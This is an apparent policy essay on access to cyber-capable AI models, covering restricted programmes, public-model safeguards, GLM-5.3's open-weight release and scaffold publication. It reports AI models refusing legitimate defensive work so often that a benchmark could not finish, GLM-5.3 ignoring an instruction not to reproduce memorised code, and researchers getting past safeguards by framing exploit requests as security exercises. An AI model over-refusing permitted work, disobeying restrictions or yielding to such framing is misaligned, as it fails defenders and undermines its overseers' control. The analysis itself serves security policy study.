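Project Glasswing gave the chosen defenders a head start, and Mosk's study suggests that they disclosed more flaws as a result, though not that they suffered fewer attacks. The programme mainly disadvantages the defenders it leaves out, such as small software companies and volunteers who maintain a single library. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports an argument by the security researcher Niels Provos and the former export-control official Saif Khan that restricting American models without a plan for foreign open-weight ones holds back American defenders without slowing the spread of the technology.

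That argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. *Alert* describes GLM-5.2 as in the same range as Mythos at finding bugs. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, so in July the restrictions still kept considerable exploit-building ability from attackers. By the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, the restrictions kept back much less.

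Defenders without access to a restricted model also lose less if they can get similar results from a public model in a good scaffold. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without restricted models, which are often expensive and hard to get. It cites AISLE, which claims its system outperforms Mythos in several tests. But few volunteer maintainers could build such a system, so this mainly helps excluded defenders who have some expertise.

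Verified access lets in more people. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer can then relax its safeguards, as OpenAI did in June when it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. It can also close an account if it detects misuse.

Registration works best for established companies. Someone who maintains a widely used program in their spare time may have no organisation to register, and a company dealing with a break-in may not have time to wait for approval. Verifying who a user is also gives only partial evidence of what they will do. An attacker who steals an approved user's login details gets the same access until someone notices.

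### Safeguards on a public model

A developer can release the same model to the public with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. The public version reaches many more defenders, and Anthropic can change its safeguards or withdraw it.

Attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A maintainer may want a working exploit to test a patch, and an investigator has to ask about malicious programs. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On BountyBench, refusals may also have hidden part of the benefit of a better scaffold.

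Axios reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped US frontier models from helping. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. It had the expertise to switch quickly, but a hospital or a town council might not.

Looser safeguards may stop few serious attackers, because a safeguard that relies on the stated purpose of a request mostly stops people who state a malicious one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none that asked it to build an exploit as part of a technical task. Ament and colleagues presented their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise and triggered no safeguards from any provider of GLM-5.3.

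Stronger safeguards make a difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they tested only simple methods. Their result also doesn't show how many legitimate requests Claude refused, which a developer would have to count before deciding whether the safeguards are worth it.

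Refusals become harder to justify once an open-weight model can do the same work. Attackers can switch to it without legal or reputational consequences that matter to them. A defender's employer may prohibit foreign models or lack the hardware to run an open-weight model privately. A refusal may then hinder the defender more than the attacker.

### Open weights and the release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it gave access to selected security partners and worked on its safeguards. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after that.

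The strongest argument for this kind of release is that defenders whom other programmes exclude can use and adapt the model without sending their code to anyone. AISI adds that a provider can't change or discontinue a model someone has downloaded. This protects maintainers who have tuned a scaffold to one model, because the scaffold might work less well with a new version. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

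The case against releasing open weights is that attackers can also use the model freely and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec.

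Two weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to fix software. The public Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied took a median of 19 days to reach a release. A flaw that one of Z.ai's partners found on the first day could easily have still been unpatched on users' machines when Z.ai released the weights. The delay did give Z.ai time for safety tests, and the company could have postponed the release further if the tests had gone badly.

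Defenders who adopt the model also take on a risk, because it may not obey their restrictions. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises checking how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access. Unlike a large company, a volunteer maintainer probably can't run such checks.

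Opinion on open-weight models remains divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about cyber-capable ones three days after Z.ai's announcement, though OpenAI competes with their developers. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* His best guess was that defensive work had accelerated out of public view, and he took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working. A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. That may be right in the long run, but delaying criminals' access by even a few months helps organisations that use the time to install patches.

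### Publishing a scaffold

Publishing a scaffold is also a release decision, and it affects models that are already public. A scaffold that doubled the number of working exploits from an open-weight model would raise the risk from every copy of that model, whatever its developer had found in testing. Publication also could not be undone, since others could copy the code on the first day.

A scaffold is much easier to replace than a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but Carlini and colleagues described the scaffold they used with it in a few paragraphs. The scaffold runs the model in Claude Code on an isolated machine, points each agent at a different file and has another agent check the reports. A capable attacker could build something similar without the description, so publishing it probably revealed little. If withholding a scaffold would delay skilled attackers by only a week,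 the decision to withhold it matters mainly for people who couldn't build one themselves.

Those people include both attackers and defenders. A published scaffold might let a volunteer maintainer scan a project for the first time, and it might let a beginner attack one. Which effect is larger depends partly on what the scaffold does. A tool that tests patches or rejects false alarms saves work that mostly falls on defenders. One that chooses targets, delivers exploits and avoids detection is useful mainly to attackers and authorised testers. Tools that find vulnerabilities fall between the two.

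The history of fuzzers supports publication, but fuzzers came to help defenders only partly because the tools were published. Carlini and colleagues point to OSS-Fuzz, which devotes significant resources to securing important open-source software. Scaffold developers who want a similar result may need to run their scaffolds for maintainers or pay someone else to do so.

Publication also lets other people check the author's claims. For example, an independent test of AISLE's public scanner found many false alarms that AISLE's own results had not shown. A maintainer can't test a private product this way before relying on it.

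There is also evidence that attackers use public agents against serious targets. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report doesn't say how much the agents contributed or whether the attackers could have built their own.

An author has options between publishing a whole scaffold and publishing nothing. They could publish the parts that check patches and withhold the parts that build exploits, or offer the whole scaffold as a service that scans only code the user controls. Withholding the exploit-building parts would make it harder for defenders to check patches, because the best check on a patch is often a new attack. The author can withdraw a service later, but defenders have to send their code to someone else to use it.

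### How uplift and reversibility combine

The same considerations apply to releasing a model or a scaffold. The table below uses invented success rates for a model in its old scaffold and a new one. By every measure of uplift used so far, attack gains more than patching in the first row and less in the second. In the third row, the two gains are equal only in percentage points, so anyone who treats that result as neutral has chosen percentage points over the other measures.

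Most real decisions belong in the last row. Anthropic had detailed results on exploitation when it restricted Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at patching. They don't say whether the two gains were equal, or how much a scaffold would add to each. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on finding and exploiting flaws before releasing the model, but the uplift for patching is unknown there too. Anthropic could still change its decision after learning more, but Z.ai could not undo its release.

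| Uplift from the new scaffold | If the release is reversible | If the release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours attack:** exploits 10% → 30%, correct patches 60% → 65% | Selective access may keep most of the defensive benefit. Its value depends on how well the developer can tell users apart and how quickly it notices misuse. | The main consideration is whether attackers already have an equivalent. If they don't, a delay helps only if defenders have access in the meantime and users install the fixes. |
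| **Favours defence:** exploits 10% → 12%, correct patches 60% → 85% | Exclusions and refusals become more costly, because they withhold the larger gain. The developer can still restrict access if a later scaffold helps attackers more. | Defenders keep the benefit permanently, including offline use. But a later scaffold could reverse the result, and software that never receives patches becomes less safe even if it doesn't. |
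| **Favours neither in points:** exploits 10% → 20%, correct patches 60% → 70% | The outcome depends on who adopts the scaffold and how fast patches reach users. The developer can widen access as defenders become able to handle more reports. | The developer can't respond if attackers adopt the scaffold faster. Routers and other devices without updates weigh more heavily, since their owners get none of the benefit. |
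| **Unknown:** exploits 10% → 30%, patching not tested | A limited release can supply the missing evidence if the developer measures patching and triage as well as misuse. Defenders outside the programme bear the cost of waiting. | The developer has to allow for a bad result and for better scaffolds later. Waiting to test patching costs less if no equivalent is about to appear, and gains less if one is. |
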